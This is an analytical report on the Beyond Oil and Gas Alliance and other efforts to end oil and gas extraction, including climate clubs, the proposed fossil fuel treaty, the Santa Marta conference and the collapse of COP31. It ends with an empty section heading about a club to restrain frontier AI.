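BOGA accepts that fairness requires money and calls for more finance and support for economies that depend on oil and gas. This is right in principle, but the BOGA Fund is small. At an assumed $60 a barrel, Colombia's 2025 oil output was worth about 800 times as much. Germany, one of the world's richest countries, planned to give its coal regions €40 billion. Until someone offers help on a comparable scale, a finance minister in Bogotá or Nairobi has good reason to be sceptical.

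### Will rivals replace the oil?

If one exporter cuts output, others may supply the missing oil. Saudi Arabia alone raised its output by 552,000 barrels a day in 2025, more than six times what BOGA's core members produce. The Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers (CAPP) made a version of this argument against a far milder measure than an end date for production. It opposed adding the cost of a carbon price to Canadian oil and gas "when no other directly competing country has done so".

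Replacement is rarely complete, however, because the higher price also leads consumers to use less. When a group of countries withholds oil, a simple model gives the share of the withheld oil that nobody burns:

*share left unburned = d ÷ (d + (1 − m) × s)*

Here *d* is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, *s* is the percentage by which outsiders raise their output in response to the same rise, and *m* is the group's share of world production before it acts. Suppose, for illustration, *d* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.6. For a group as small as BOGA's core, *m* is close to zero, so about a third of the withheld oil stays unburned. For a group with half of world production, half of it does.

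With these numbers, an exporter that acts almost alone has to give up three barrels to keep one from being burned. It loses the revenue from all three, while its rivals sell two more barrels at a higher price. The sacrifice still cuts emissions, but it is expensive, and a Norwegian or Canadian minister can fairly ask whether the same money would cut more elsewhere.

Large producers have stayed out partly because they fear that others would replace any output they gave up. BOGA's answer is joint action, which works only once large producers have joined. Each would lose less by joining if the others already had, but BOGA asks every government to commit without knowing whether any large producer will.

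## What has the alliance changed beyond its members?

BOGA's core members produce about 0.09 per cent of the world's oil, so the alliance can hardly have changed world output on its own. But its founders also wanted to persuade and help other governments. BOGA has since pushed for stronger language at the UN climate talks and paid for studies in countries that depend on oil revenue.

### World output

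When a country gives up producing oil, rivals replace part of it, so world output falls by less than the country's own cut. Economists call this leakage. Denmark's climate ministry expected the country's 2020 agreement to keep about 151 million barrels of oil equivalent in the ground. Even with no leakage, that would save only a day and a half of world oil output at the 2025 rate. Assuming instead that a third stays unburned, as in the earlier example of a small group acting almost alone, the world would burn about 50 million barrels less over three decades, or half a day's output.

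### Fossil fuels in the COP28 agreement

BOGA's best claim to wider influence is the agreement reached at COP28 in Dubai in December 2023, in which nearly 200 countries called on one another to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". No earlier UN climate summit had named all fossil fuels in a decision.

The push had failed a year before at COP27, where India proposed that the Glasgow summit's language on phasing down coal also cover oil and gas. Green and van Asselt (2022), in *COP27 flinched on phasing out ‘all fossil fuels’*, counted more than 80 supporters, including the European Union and the United States. But the summits decide by consensus, and the proposal was not adopted. BOGA says it then began convening the governments that had called for a phase-out, to prepare for a better result the following year.

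Energy Monitor reported that in the first week of COP28 in Dubai, journalists asked 11 of the alliance's ministers whether the summit could succeed without a phase-out, and all 11 said no. On 11 December, while delegates waited for a new draft, the alliance presented a joint demand to the press, according to its *BOGA releases a joint call to action at COP28*.

Sixteen of the 24 members signed the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's call. The eight that didn't were Costa Rica, which had co-founded BOGA, Washington State, both associates, and four of the seven friends (Chile, Italy, Kenya and Luxembourg). This suggests that BOGA was not a disciplined bloc, although a missing signature doesn't prove disagreement, since Chile and Kenya belonged to the wider group of countries pressing for strong language in Dubai.

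The new draft came out the same day and no longer mentioned a phase-out. It listed actions that countries "could" take, including reducing the production and consumption of fossil fuels. Eamon Ryan, the Irish minister, had signed BOGA's call and was negotiating on finance for the EU. He threatened to walk out, according to Carbon Brief's *COP28* (2023), which traced the wording through each draft. Two days later, the final version replaced the optional list with a firmer request.

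| What BOGA asked for on 11 December | What countries agreed on 13 December |
|---|---|
| A phase-out of all fossil fuels | "Transitioning away from" fossil fuels in energy systems |
| A peak in fossil fuel production and consumption this decade | "Accelerating action in this critical decade", with no near-term target for fossil fuels |
| Net zero carbon dioxide by 2050 | Net zero by 2050 |
| Targets for renewables and energy efficiency | Tripling renewable capacity and doubling the rate of efficiency improvement by 2030 |

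The final text was stronger than the draft of 11 December in most respects, but it dropped the phrase "both consumption and production of fossil fuels". This was an awkward loss for an alliance that exists to limit production. Carbon Brief also points out that "calls on" is the weakest term such decisions use to invite action.

### Who else pushed for it?

The "transition" wording that broke the deadlock came from outside BOGA. *How COP's fossil fuel taboo was finally broken by the Emiratis* (Legendre and Couronne, 2023) traces similar language to a November deal between Australia and Pacific island states. Australia and Norway, neither of them in BOGA, used the word "transition" on the night of 11 December, when the talks were close to failing. An Emirati negotiator told the two journalists that she considered "phase out" a campaign term and "transitioning" the language of international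 policy.

Legendre and Couronne credit several others and do not mention BOGA. More than 100 countries confronted the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber, with the prospect of no deal. The United States helped secure China's agreement, a month after the two governments made a joint statement in California. The Emirati hosts held more than 40 consultations in the final month.

The International Energy Agency also influenced the summit. IDDRI, a French think tank, credits the agency's five criteria for success with much of the summit's attention to energy. On the second day, the agency and the Emirati presidency jointly acknowledged that fossil fuel demand and supply had to "phase down this decade".

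Denmark's report on the summit to its own parliament is more telling, because Denmark co-chairs BOGA and had good reason to promote its work. Center for international klima og energi's *Referat fra COP28 i Dubai, de Forenede Arabiske Emirater* (2023) attributes the stronger text to further consultations and "massive pressure" from the High Ambition Coalition, a different group of countries that campaigns for tougher climate decisions. It mentions BOGA's call several pages later, among activities outside the formal negotiations, and describes it as an attempt to create momentum. The two groups share members, however, so a minister pressing Al Jaber on behalf of one often represented both.

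Dan Jørgensen, a founder of BOGA, gave the alliance a second route into the talks. The summit's presidency asked him and Barbara Creecy of South Africa to lead ministerial consultations on the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly progress review, which produced the fossil fuel text. The role gave him unusual access but also obliged him to seek a compromise. The Danish report says the pair concentrated on cross-cutting issues and international cooperation. According to the COP28 Presidency, two other ministers, from Singapore and Norway, handled emission cuts.

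### Influence or coincidence?

BOGA launched and convened governments, and two years later the world agreed to move away from fossil fuels. This sequence doesn't show that the alliance contributed to the agreement, because the order of events would be the same if it had made no difference.

Carbon Brief reports that 106 countries backed a phase-out before the Dubai talks, and at least 127 did as the talks went on. More than 80 had already supported India's milder proposal for a phase-down before BOGA, by its own account, began convening countries. BOGA can therefore claim some part in enlarging the coalition and strengthening its demand to a phase-out, but most of those countries had accepted the basic idea without its help.

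To find out how large that part was, a researcher would need to know which governments attended BOGA's meetings and when each first supported a phase-out. If those that attended changed position sooner than similar governments that didn't, that would be good evidence that BOGA had influenced them. Testimony from opponents would be stronger evidence than testimony from members, especially if a Saudi or Emirati negotiator said that BOGA had made a weaker text harder to defend. Drafting papers could also show whether any country's submission borrowed the alliance's wording.

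Judging by the public record, BOGA probably helped to keep phase-out in the negotiations long enough for "transitioning away" to look like a compromise, but there is no good evidence that the agreement would have failed without it. If the High Ambition Coalition turned out to have already organised the same governments around the same demand, BOGA would have contributed almost nothing.

### Can a ban build a norm?

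A COP decision has little legal force, so its value depends largely on whether it changes what governments consider acceptable. Fergus Green, a political theorist, argued three years before BOGA's launch that national bans could have this effect even in countries that produced very little.

Green (2018) observes in *The logic of fossil fuel bans* that economists judge climate policies by efficiency, and that bans rarely do well by that measure. A ban implies that drilling for oil is wrong, while a carbon tax just makes burning it more expensive. Bans follow what Green calls a "logic of appropriateness", in which a government asks how a state like itself ought to behave and gives less weight to costs and benefits.

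Green expects domestic campaigners to find it easier to rally people against a drilling project than for a tax, because the project also threatens local health or land. He also expects each ban to make the banned activity look less acceptable abroad, so that continuing it becomes more embarrassing. In his account, states that see themselves as climate leaders and have little to lose act first, then recruit others. He offers France's 2017 law as a plausible example.

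He also argues that such bans need little enforcement. Other governments and campaigners can see a coal power station from the ground or by satellite, so a club can rely on public declarations without penalties or elaborate reporting. This works well for coal but less well for BOGA, whose members stop issuing licences but let companies use the old ones. An observer who saw a new Danish platform by satellite would have to check the date and terms of its licence to know whether Denmark had broken its promise.

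Critics call bans in countries with little to extract "merely symbolic". In IPPR's *Anti-fossil fuel norms*, Green replies that these countries are the right place to begin, because the industry there is too weak to stop a ban and the number of bans can grow quickly. A more serious objection is that the norm does not bind the countries that matter, the producers. Green answers that producers are not "monolithic entities". Australia has people who want to stop coal mining as well as people who profit from it, and bans elsewhere strengthen the opponents' case at home.

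Oil exporters have sometimes behaved as if they feared this. During COP28 the head of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, wrote to its members urging them to reject any text aimed at fossil fuels rather than emissions. He warned that pressure on the industry might "reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". Exporters would have had less reason to fight over the wording of a non-binding decision if they had thought it would have no effect.

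New Zealand's exit counts against Green's argument, which requires a government to face some social penalty for defying the norm. New Zealand seems to have faced very little. Its quiet withdrawal suggests some discomfort, but not enough to stop it from reopening the seabed.

Among producers outside BOGA, Britain comes closest to being a success for the alliance, since it has ended licensing for new fields. But Labour based its case on the policy's effect on energy bills, an argument it could have made even if BOGA had never existed.

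Green's theory predicted rather well which states would join BOGA. It also predicts that adoption will speed up once enough states have acted, but BOGA has had no confirmed new member since December 2023. Green doesn't say how many bans are enough, so a three-year pause can't refute him, though the cascade is still a forecast. Leakage also works against a cascade, because each additional ban increases the reward for staying out.

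The norm's spread may depend on whether poorer countries think it is fair. Van Asselt and Green (2023), in *COP26 and the dynamics of anti‐fossil fuel norms*, found that governments were increasingly adopting norms against fossil fuels but still disputed their content and how rich and poor countries should cooperate on them. *Fuelling injustice*, which draws on expert interviews, concluded that the norms were not widely accepted and that much of the dispute concerned equity. BOGA has also made its position less clear by accepting friends that are still expanding extraction. When the alliance announced new friends at COP27, Oil Change International's *Civil society reacts to announcements from the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance* asked how it would deal with those "actively pursuing more fossil fuel extraction", and named Italy.

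### What the BOGA Fund pays for

BOGA addresses equity mainly through its fund, which it announced at COP27 in 2022 and has since doubled to $20 million. Any national or regional government in the Global South that produces oil or gas, or might do so, can apply without joining BOGA, according to the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *BOGA Fund*. The government makes the request, and organisations outside government carry out the work. By 2025 the fund had programmes in Colombia, Kenya, Brazil, Barbados and Nigeria.

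The grants pay for research and consultation. Colombia and Kenya were the first recipients, with $1 million announced at COP28, according to The Star's *Kenya to receive Sh153 million to hasten transition from fossil fuels* (2023). The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *Funding available for activities that support just transitions beyond oil and gas* describes both programmes as analytical groundwork and talks with affected groups. BOGA has published much less about Brazil and Barbados than about Nigeria.

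Nigeria's programme is worth $800,000 over two years from late 2025. It will estimate how a transition would affect the country's oil and gas revenue, its workers and related industries, then develop options for other sectors, with a focus on young people. Nigeria's climate council designed it with a working group that included the petroleum ministry, two industry regulators and the national oil company, according to the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *Nigeria becomes fifth country to establish a programme under the BOGA Fund*.

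Bringing in the oil ministry was sensible, because a plan that only the environment ministry has read is unlikely to affect the budget. But the oil ministry's involvement also shapes the programme's purpose. When the programme launched in February 2026, Chukwumerije Okereke, who heads one of the organisations carrying it out, said Nigeria's challenge was "not simply to transition away from fossil fuels" but to manage the risks of a changing energy system (ThisDay, *FG Launches BOGA Fund to Support Economic Diversification, Resilience*, 2026). A government could use such a study to prepare for lower oil demand while it continues to issue licences.

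In June 2026 the fund added Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and Chad, under a scheme to help oil producers write the COP28 commitment into their national climate plans. Kazakhstan pumps around 1.7 million barrels a day, about 40 per cent more than BOGA's members and friends combined. Chad pumps about 130,000 and aims to reach 250,000 by 2030, according to Argus Media's *Kazakhstan, Chad to get fossil fuel transition funding* (2026).

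The alliance's grants have reached producers that its membership rules never would, but no grant is known to have led a government to refuse, cancel or stop offering a licence. Colombia halted new exploration contracts about a year before it received its grant, and Kenya has planned more oil development since receiving its own.

A few hundred thousand dollars may be too little to bring about a licensing decision, and Nigeria's researchers have barely started. BOGA describes the fund as a catalyst that should help governments ask for larger sums, so the first visible success would be a development bank or a rich government paying for a plan that began with one of these studies. A finance ministry budgeting for lower oil income because of such a study would also count.

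### Private talks with producers

BOGA also began closed-door dialogues between major oil and gas producers and consumers in 2022–2023, and later widened its talks to finance ministries and international financial institutions. The idea is reasonable because an importer that expects to need much less gas in 2040 can tell its suppliers before they pay to develop fields that would sell into that market. Exporters are also more likely to discuss decline frankly if nobody reports what they say.

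Secrecy helps to attract them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the results. They can see, however, that BOGA can bring together governments that would not join it. At COP30 in 2025, it and the European Commission hosted a ministerial discussion on how to carry out the COP28 agreement. Dan Jørgensen, by then the EU's energy commissioner, opened it alongside the British minister responsible for net zero, according to the alliance's *High-level dialogue co-hosted by the European Commission and BOGA at COP30*.

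### Would a softer pledge attract more states?

BOGA is one of several phase-out clubs, whose members commit to end or reduce a particular substance, process or technology. In *Fossil fuel phase-out clubs*, Koppenborg (2025) summarises her comparison of six such clubs, including BOGA, the coal alliance, the Global Methane Pledge, the Climate and Clean Air Coalition and the Zero Routine Flaring Initiative, whose members promise to stop burning off unwanted gas at oil wells.

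She judged effectiveness by how much of the problem the members account for, how much they have to do and whether they do it. The paper's abstract, on the Technical University of Munich's website, adds two more points of comparison: what members gain and what role the club plays in the UN climate regime.

The Global Methane Pledge came out best. Its members collectively aim to cut methane emissions by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030, and each contributes what it can. Koppenborg counted 155 members, and the Environmental Investigation Agency (2026) later reported 160 countries. Members account for about 60 per cent of global methane emissions, according to van Asselt. The flaring initiative came out worst. Angola and Cameroon reduced their flaring substantially, but Canada, the Republic of Congo and Russia flared more after joining and faced no consequences.

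BOGA's weakness in this comparison is that it is hard to join. Koppenborg found that clubs asking for a phase-down attract more members than clubs asking for a full phase-out. A government can repair leaking pipelines to help meet the methane target and still sell gas, but a core member of BOGA has to plan for the end of the industry. Koppenborg also found no support for the common assumption that small clubs are more ambitious. For example, the methane pledge has a more concrete commitment than the smaller Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which had 84 members.

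Six clubs are too few to show that the wording of the pledge made the difference. Cutting methane leaks is cheaper than cutting oil production, because a company can sell the gas it stops leaking. The coal alliance also demands a full phase-out, but had 30 national members within about two years, more than BOGA has gathered in five. This suggests that the cost of a pledge matters at least as much as whether it requires a phase-down or a phase-out.

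Koppenborg probably overstates how hard it is to join BOGA at its lower levels, too. She says even associates must make a fundamental intervention in their energy systems, but a government can qualify as an associate just by ending research funding. BOGA still has only one associate, so an easier first step doesn't seem to overcome governments' objection to the alliance's goal.

A pledge to phase down production, by cutting members' combined oil and gas output by a fixed share, might interest a producer that will never name an end date. The negotiations in Dubai offer some support for this, since about 127 countries would accept "phase-out" and nearly 200 accepted "transitioning away". But each member could wait for the others to make the cuts, unless the club divided up the target and checked the results.

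BOGA is currently poorly equipped for verification. Global Data Lab's *Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance*, an entry in a database of international climate initiatives, records no defined targets for the alliance and gives it 0.33 on an accountability index. Koppenborg warns that even for the methane pledge, there is too little recent data to tell whether members are complying. She estimates that full compliance could help hold warming to 2 °C, but that the pledge would need deeper cuts to help hold it to 1.5 °C.

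## How does a club differ from a treaty campaign in ending extraction?

Environmental treaties often include deadlines and progress reports, which BOGA lacks. In their 2022 article, van Asselt and Newell compared a club with a multilateral treaty as two ways to limit fossil fuel production. They looked at who takes part, where governments meet, what rules they accept and what persuades them to join. Both models are idealised. A club can in theory adopt binding rules, and a treaty can start with only a few states.

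### Participants, forum, rules and incentives

A club begins with governments that already want to act. Van Asselt and Newell expected these to include first movers such as France and Denmark, and countries that produce almost no fossil fuel but are very exposed to climate change. The vulnerable countries bring moral weight, and Pacific island states could block fuel shipments through their waters. Regions, cities and companies can also take part in a club. Normally only states can ratify a treaty, but it aims to include nearly all of them, including the producers that BOGA has failed to recruit.

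A club's founders can work through an existing body, such as the UN Environment Programme, or set up their own with a small secretariat, as Denmark and Costa Rica did. Treaty members usually create a conference that meets regularly to make decisions, and they might also want a scientific body to recalculate how much fuel the world can still burn. The voting rule probably matters more than the choice of institution. Van Asselt and Newell warn that if every decision needed consensus, the least willing states could veto any tighter limit.

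BOGA lets each member choose its own end date. Treaty negotiators would have to agree on common obligations, and van Asselt and Newell describe three models for these:

- fixed phase-out dates, as in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer;
- national pledges on fossil fuel supply, which each government would update regularly, as in the Paris Agreement;
- a halt to new production combined with a managed decline of existing production, adapted from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

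Under any of these, governments would argue about who should stop first. Van Asselt and Newell discuss an "extractor pays" principle, which puts the heaviest duties on wealthy countries that have already profited from extraction. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries extra time to comply. But extra time can also delay a poor country's move to cleaner energy.

A club's main weakness is that states may have little incentive to join. Everyone benefits from slower warming, whether or not they are members, so a club needs either benefits that only members receive or penalties for outsiders. The Montreal Protocol used both, restricting trade with countries that stayed out and helping poorer members pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals through its Multilateral Fund. A fossil fuel treaty could have a similar fund, but van Asselt and Newell are wary of paying governments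 directly to leave oil in the ground. Someone would have to estimate the lost revenue and check for decades that nobody had drilled. Such payments might also reward a government for threatening to drill.

Van Asselt and Newell conclude that a club is faster to set up than a treaty, although governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in less than three years. They think a treaty would do more to stop rivals from replacing lost output and would handle fairness better. They therefore expect clubs to come first and, over time, to create demand for a treaty, which they believe the world will eventually need.

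Koppenborg offers some support for the idea that clubs help bring about wider agreements. The coal alliance had drawn attention to coal power for four years before COP26 called for a "phasedown" of unabated coal, and the Global Methane Pledge built support for the wording on methane at COP28. But in both cases the result was a line in a summit decision, which is much weaker than a treaty.

Efforts to end oil and gas extraction have not followed the predicted order. The main treaty campaign began a year before BOGA and has gained supporters while BOGA has stopped growing.

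### The treaty campaign

The proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty would cover coal as well as oil and gas. Its three pillars are modeled on those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Non-proliferation" means limits on new production, "disarmament" means a managed decline of existing production, and "peaceful use" means support for countries to develop without fossil fuels.

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, which runs the campaign, divides its work into five phases. After six years it is in the second, building a bloc of supportive governments, and has no mandate to negotiate and no agreed text. In the third phase it would seek a formal mandate, inside or outside the UN. It expects negotiations to take 12 to 24 months, after which a global registry of fossil fuels would help to monitor the result.

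The treaty campaign has gained supporters. Changemakr, an Asian news site, counted 17 states in 2025, mostly small islands but also Colombia, Pakistan and Timor-Leste. Cambodia became the eighteenth at COP30 in November 2025. Its representative said that developing countries could not make the transition alone and needed climate finance and technology, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative.

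A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the number of countries supporting the treaty reached 30. Head Topics' *Thirty Nations Unite for Fossil Fuel Treaty at COP31* (2026) named Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guatemala, Panama, Kenya and Ghana among the newest supporters. A Turkish news report, *Antalya'daki COP31'de Fosil Yakıt Anlaşması'na imza atan ülke sayısı 30'a yükseldi*, added Nepal and described the 30 as having signed the treaty, but there is no treaty to sign yet.

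Much of the treaty campaign's growth from 18 to 30 supporters could have come from observers becoming full supporters. When Cambodia became the 18th country to join, the campaign also had ten observers, including Nepal, so 28 governments were already involved, according to Down To Earth's *COP30: Cambodia joins 17 countries formally pushing for fossil fuel treaty*.

The treaty's supporters produce little oil. Colombia, by far the largest producer among those named, accounts for 0.7 per cent of world output. Ghana and Pakistan together probably pump less than 250,000 barrels a day. The three countries produce about 1 per cent of world output, close to the 1.2 per cent for all of BOGA's members and friends. Colombia supplies most of both totals. If its new government stops supporting the treaty, the campaign's share falls to roughly a quarter of 1 per cent.

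### Governments in both groups

At least six of BOGA's 23 governments also support the treaty, or seven if Colombia is counted. BOGA and the treaty campaign now ask very different things of these governments.

| Government | BOGA tier | What BOGA asks now | What the treaty campaign asks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, Samoa, Tuvalu, Vanuatu | Core | Issue no licences and allow no production after an end date; in practice, never start an industry | Support the three pillars, help to develop the treaty and recruit other states |
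| Fiji, Kenya | Friend | Work towards measures that limit supply, with no deadline | The same |
| Colombia | Friend, though its new policy conflicts with BOGA's aims | The same as Fiji and Kenya | The same, if it still supports the campaign |

The treaty campaign does not yet require its supporters to change anything about extraction. A government could endorse all three pillars and still hold a licensing round. Kenya is still developing its own oil, and Timor-Leste has backed the treaty while trying to develop the Greater Sunrise gas field. A poor country can reasonably say that it will stop if everyone else does and someone helps to pay, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy.

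None of the European governments in BOGA is among the treaty's named supporters. A binding treaty suits the Pacific states better, because it would restrict other countries while they themselves would lose no production.

A treaty could be expensive for Denmark. BOGA lets it keep producing until 2050, but a treaty based on "extractor pays" would probably require a rich country with a long history of production to stop much sooner and help pay for other countries to stop. Denmark may have other reasons to stay out, including doubts that the campaign can succeed.

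### Nordhaus's club and its tariffs

In climate economics, "club" often means a much stricter arrangement than BOGA. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a group of countries that would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from countries outside the group. The tariff would be a small percentage of the value of all imported goods, whatever their carbon content, and would be meant to make staying out cost more than joining.

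Suppose a country outside the club sells $200 billion of goods a year to members, and joining would cost it $3 billion a year. A 2 per cent tariff would cost it up to $4 billion a year, so it would do better to join. If it sold members only $20 billion a year, the tariff would cost it at most $0.4 billion and it would stay out. The club therefore needs a large share of world trade from the start.

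BOGA limits extraction rather than pricing emissions, and it has no penalties. Van Asselt and Newell thought a supply-side club would probably need a legally binding agreement to penalise fossil fuel exports from countries outside it.

A more basic obstacle for BOGA is that most of its larger national economies, including France, Italy and Spain, belong to the European Union, which sets tariffs for all its members. California and Quebec cannot set tariffs either. The alliance could therefore adopt a serious trade penalty only if it persuaded the EU as a whole. Even then, a tariff on oil from non-members might mostly redirect the same oil to other buyers. World Trade Organization rules also restrict tariffs that treat trading partners differently.

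Nobody has built the climate club Nordhaus proposed. Unger's *Climate club politics* reviewed 136 publications and found that research concentrates on hypothetical clubs, while existing ones mostly share knowledge, raise awareness and help governments make policy. None of the existing clubs imposes tariffs. The EU charges for the carbon in some imports, but Unger treats this as domestic policy because the EU is not a climate club.

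Models such as Nordhaus's show that a club with trade penalties could attract reluctant countries, but they give no reason to expect the same of a voluntary club like BOGA.

### Could importers help exporters to stop?

A club that included both importers and exporters could offer producers a benefit instead of a penalty. For example, importers could say how much oil or gas they expected to buy over the next 20 years, and buy it from club members first. In return, exporters would stop opening fields that would push their combined output above that amount.

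An exporter might sell 1 million barrels a day to the club and be considering a $10 billion new field. The importers promise to buy its full output now, 800,000 barrels a day in ten years and 500,000 in 15. If its existing fields are declining at about that rate, it can cancel the new field without losing its customers. It saves the $10 billion and has a steadier income to plan around, while the importers get a more secure supply as they cut their consumption.

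This would ease the worry that a country's rivals will take its market. Van Asselt and Newell describe a further inducement, in which existing members promise deeper cuts if a reluctant country joins. An importer could promise to reserve more of its purchases for members each time another exporter joined.

The arrangement would be difficult to enforce. Companies buy most oil, so governments would have to direct them through contracts or trade rules. An exporter could still develop the field and sell its oil to countries outside the club. If electric cars spread faster than expected, importers might be committed to buying oil they no longer needed. Gas would be a better place to start, because exporters often sell it under long contracts and depend on particular pipelines or terminals.

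BOGA's private talks between producers and consumers could help to prepare such an agreement.

### A treaty that waits for enough producers

A treaty can protect early joiners by taking effect only after enough others have joined. Many treaties require a minimum number of countries, and some also require those countries to account for a set share of the problem.

In an example with invented figures, four producers each supply 20 per cent of the world's oil, and many small producers supply the rest. The treaty would make each member cut output by a tenth. Each cut costs the member making it $12 billion a year but brings each of the four producers $5 billion in benefits, through less climate damage and a higher price for the oil they still sell.

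| Producers that cut | Annual result for each that cuts, $ billion | Annual result for each of the four that does not, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| One | −7 | +5 |
| Two | −2 | +10 |
| Three | +3 | +15 |
| Four | +8 | None left out |

In a club without a threshold, the first producer to cut loses $7 billion a year. If a second producer also cuts, both are still worse off than if neither had, so no producer acting only in its own interest would go first.

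Suppose the treaty takes effect only when its members supply 60 per cent of the world's oil. The first producer can then ratify without risk, because nobody has to cut anything if fewer than three join, and each gains $3 billion if three do. The threshold also limits replacement by rivals. If one of these producers withheld oil alone, others would replace about 62 per cent of it, assuming consumers and outsiders respond as in the earlier comparison of large producers. If three withheld oil together, others would replace about 44 per cent.

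Each producer would rather stay out while the other three cut, because it would gain $15 billion by doing so. All four may therefore wait for someone else to complete the group, in which case the treaty would never take effect.

Raising the threshold to 80 per cent removes this temptation, because the treaty then takes effect only if all four producers join. Each would gain $8 billion by joining and nothing by refusing. But the higher threshold also gives each producer a veto. If one producer's costs were $25 billion instead of $12 billion, it would lose $5 billion even if all four joined, and its refusal would block the treaty for the other three.

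The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, ran into this problem. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power. The protocol did not enter into force until 2005.

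A threshold can also make support look stronger than it is. A government might ratify for the publicity if it was confident that the treaty would never bind it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by giving ratifying states some duties immediately, such as reporting their production plans, and leaving the cuts for later.

### The Santa Marta conference

In April 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a conference on moving away from fossil fuels that was neither a club with entry conditions nor a treaty negotiation. They announced it at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, after the summit's final text left out fossil fuels. Twenty-four countries supported a declaration that accompanied the announcement, according to Tethys, a US government database. At least 11 of them were BOGA members or friends, including Denmark, Ireland, Chile and Kenya.

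The conference attracted many more governments than BOGA has. *Countries representing one-third of global GDP move to operationalise fossil fuel phase-down* (Down To Earth, 2026) counted 57 countries. *Colombia gets ball rolling on fossil fuel shift talks* (Parolin, 2026) quoted Colombian officials as saying that these countries produced about a fifth of the world's oil and consumed a third of it. Their output was around 16 times that of all BOGA's members and friends.

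A third is a more plausible estimate of the participants' share of the world economy than the figure of more than half in Common Dreams' *'Only the Beginning'*. The United States and China, which did not attend, together produce more than 40 per cent of world GDP, so the participants' share could exceed half only if almost every other major economy had attended.

Canada, Norway, Angola and Brazil took part in the talks in Colombia, according to TAG24's *Fossil fuel exit talks wrap in Colombia*. Colombia did not invite China, Russia, Saudi Arabia or the United States. Daniela Duran, a Colombian official, told Parolin that the hosts wanted only countries that were "already convinced" and ready to work on solutions. The hosts must have applied this standard loosely, since Canada and Norway kept to their existing positions on production and Nigeria called for a phase-down instead of a phase-out.

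The meeting produced no new commitments to end extraction. Its main results were plans for further cooperation:

- help for countries writing national roadmaps away from fossil fuels;
- work on debt, finance and other economic barriers;
- work to align the plans of producers and consumers, so that trade can shrink in an orderly way and companies don't build fields nobody will need;
- a scientific panel to advise governments and a group to coordinate existing initiatives, which might include BOGA.

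The third item is the closest any of these processes has come to a club of importers and exporters. It is a plan for discussion, with no agreed volumes or promises to buy.

During the conference, France presented a roadmap to end coal power by 2027, oil use by 2045 and gas use by 2050. French law requires most domestic oil and gas production to end by 2040, so France plans to keep importing after it has largely stopped producing. BOGA covers only the 2040 production deadline. A roadmap can cover both production and use, which makes it more useful to an exporter trying to judge future demand.

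Some participants had wanted a treaty. Before the conference, 19 national and regional governments contributed to a joint summary of positions that recommended, among other measures, a treaty to halt new fossil fuel exploration immediately, according to Down To Earth's *19 governments call for fossil fuel phase-out roadmap, global finance push* (2026). Campaigners also demanded a treaty. Climate Action Network International said the hosts' conclusions fell short of civil society's proposals, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Civil society vows enforcement as Santa Marta plants seeds* (2026). Kumi Naidoo, president of the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, was more hopeful and saw the start of a process that could lead to binding rules.

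If it did, attendance would be a poor guide to ratification. Even a treaty that needed ratification by producers of only 20 per cent of the world's oil would require nearly every producer in Santa Marta to join, including Canada and Norway. A 50 per cent threshold would also require several of the biggest producers that Colombia left off the list. Canada and Norway could attend comfortably because the meeting did not require them to produce less, and they might well have stayed away from a treaty negotiation.

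### Ireland, Tuvalu and the collapse at COP31

The Santa Marta process has continued despite the withdrawal of Colombia, one of its founders. Ireland and Tuvalu formally took over as hosts at COP31 in November 2026. They will hold the second conference in two parts, according to The Irish Times' *Cop31* (2026). Ireland plans to bring experts, campaigners and policymakers to Dublin in late May or early June 2027, and political leaders will then meet in Tuvalu from 26 July.

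Both hosts belong to BOGA and Tuvalu also supports the treaty, which should help the three efforts work together. The hosts can convene other governments and set an agenda, but they cannot offer an exporter a large market or much money. Tuvalu, for example, has only about 11,000 people.

The rest of COP31 gave governments a strong reason to look for another forum. The summit ended on 22 November, almost 50 hours late and without an overall agreement, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The Arab Group and Russia rejected an early draft that mentioned fossil fuels, and the next version omitted the reference after Saudi objections, as allAfrica reported. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others then refused to accept a text without one. Darragh O'Brien, Ireland's climate minister, called the omission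 "unconscionable" when he spoke for the EU in the closing session, according to allAfrica.

Because the summit decided by consensus, Saudi Arabia and its allies could keep fossil fuels out of the text, and their opponents could block a text that omitted fossil fuels. The summit passed separate decisions on other matters but produced no new political statement on fossil fuels, and the COP28 agreement still stands.

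Governments made more progress where they did not need everyone's approval. By the end of the summit, 27 had published or promised roadmaps, according to El Comercio's *El balance final de la COP 31*. Denmark presented its plan at the summit. Spain, Portugal and Luxembourg said theirs would follow, and Vanuatu and Tuvalu were preparing a regional one. All six belong to BOGA, as does France, so its members account for a good part of what the Santa Marta process has produced so far.

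The process has no formal place in the UN talks. The EU wanted the COP31 outcome to reflect it, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, but COP31 produced no overall outcome. The process's standing depends on whether governments keep attending and whether their roadmaps change what they license or buy.

Clubs could still come first and a treaty later, as Van Asselt and Newell describe, and a standing conference could be a step between the two. The producer-consumer talks planned in Santa Marta are the best early test, because if an exporter cancelled a field after its customers shared their plans, that would be a result neither BOGA nor the treaty campaign is known to have achieved.

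## Which states could form a club to restrain frontier AI?

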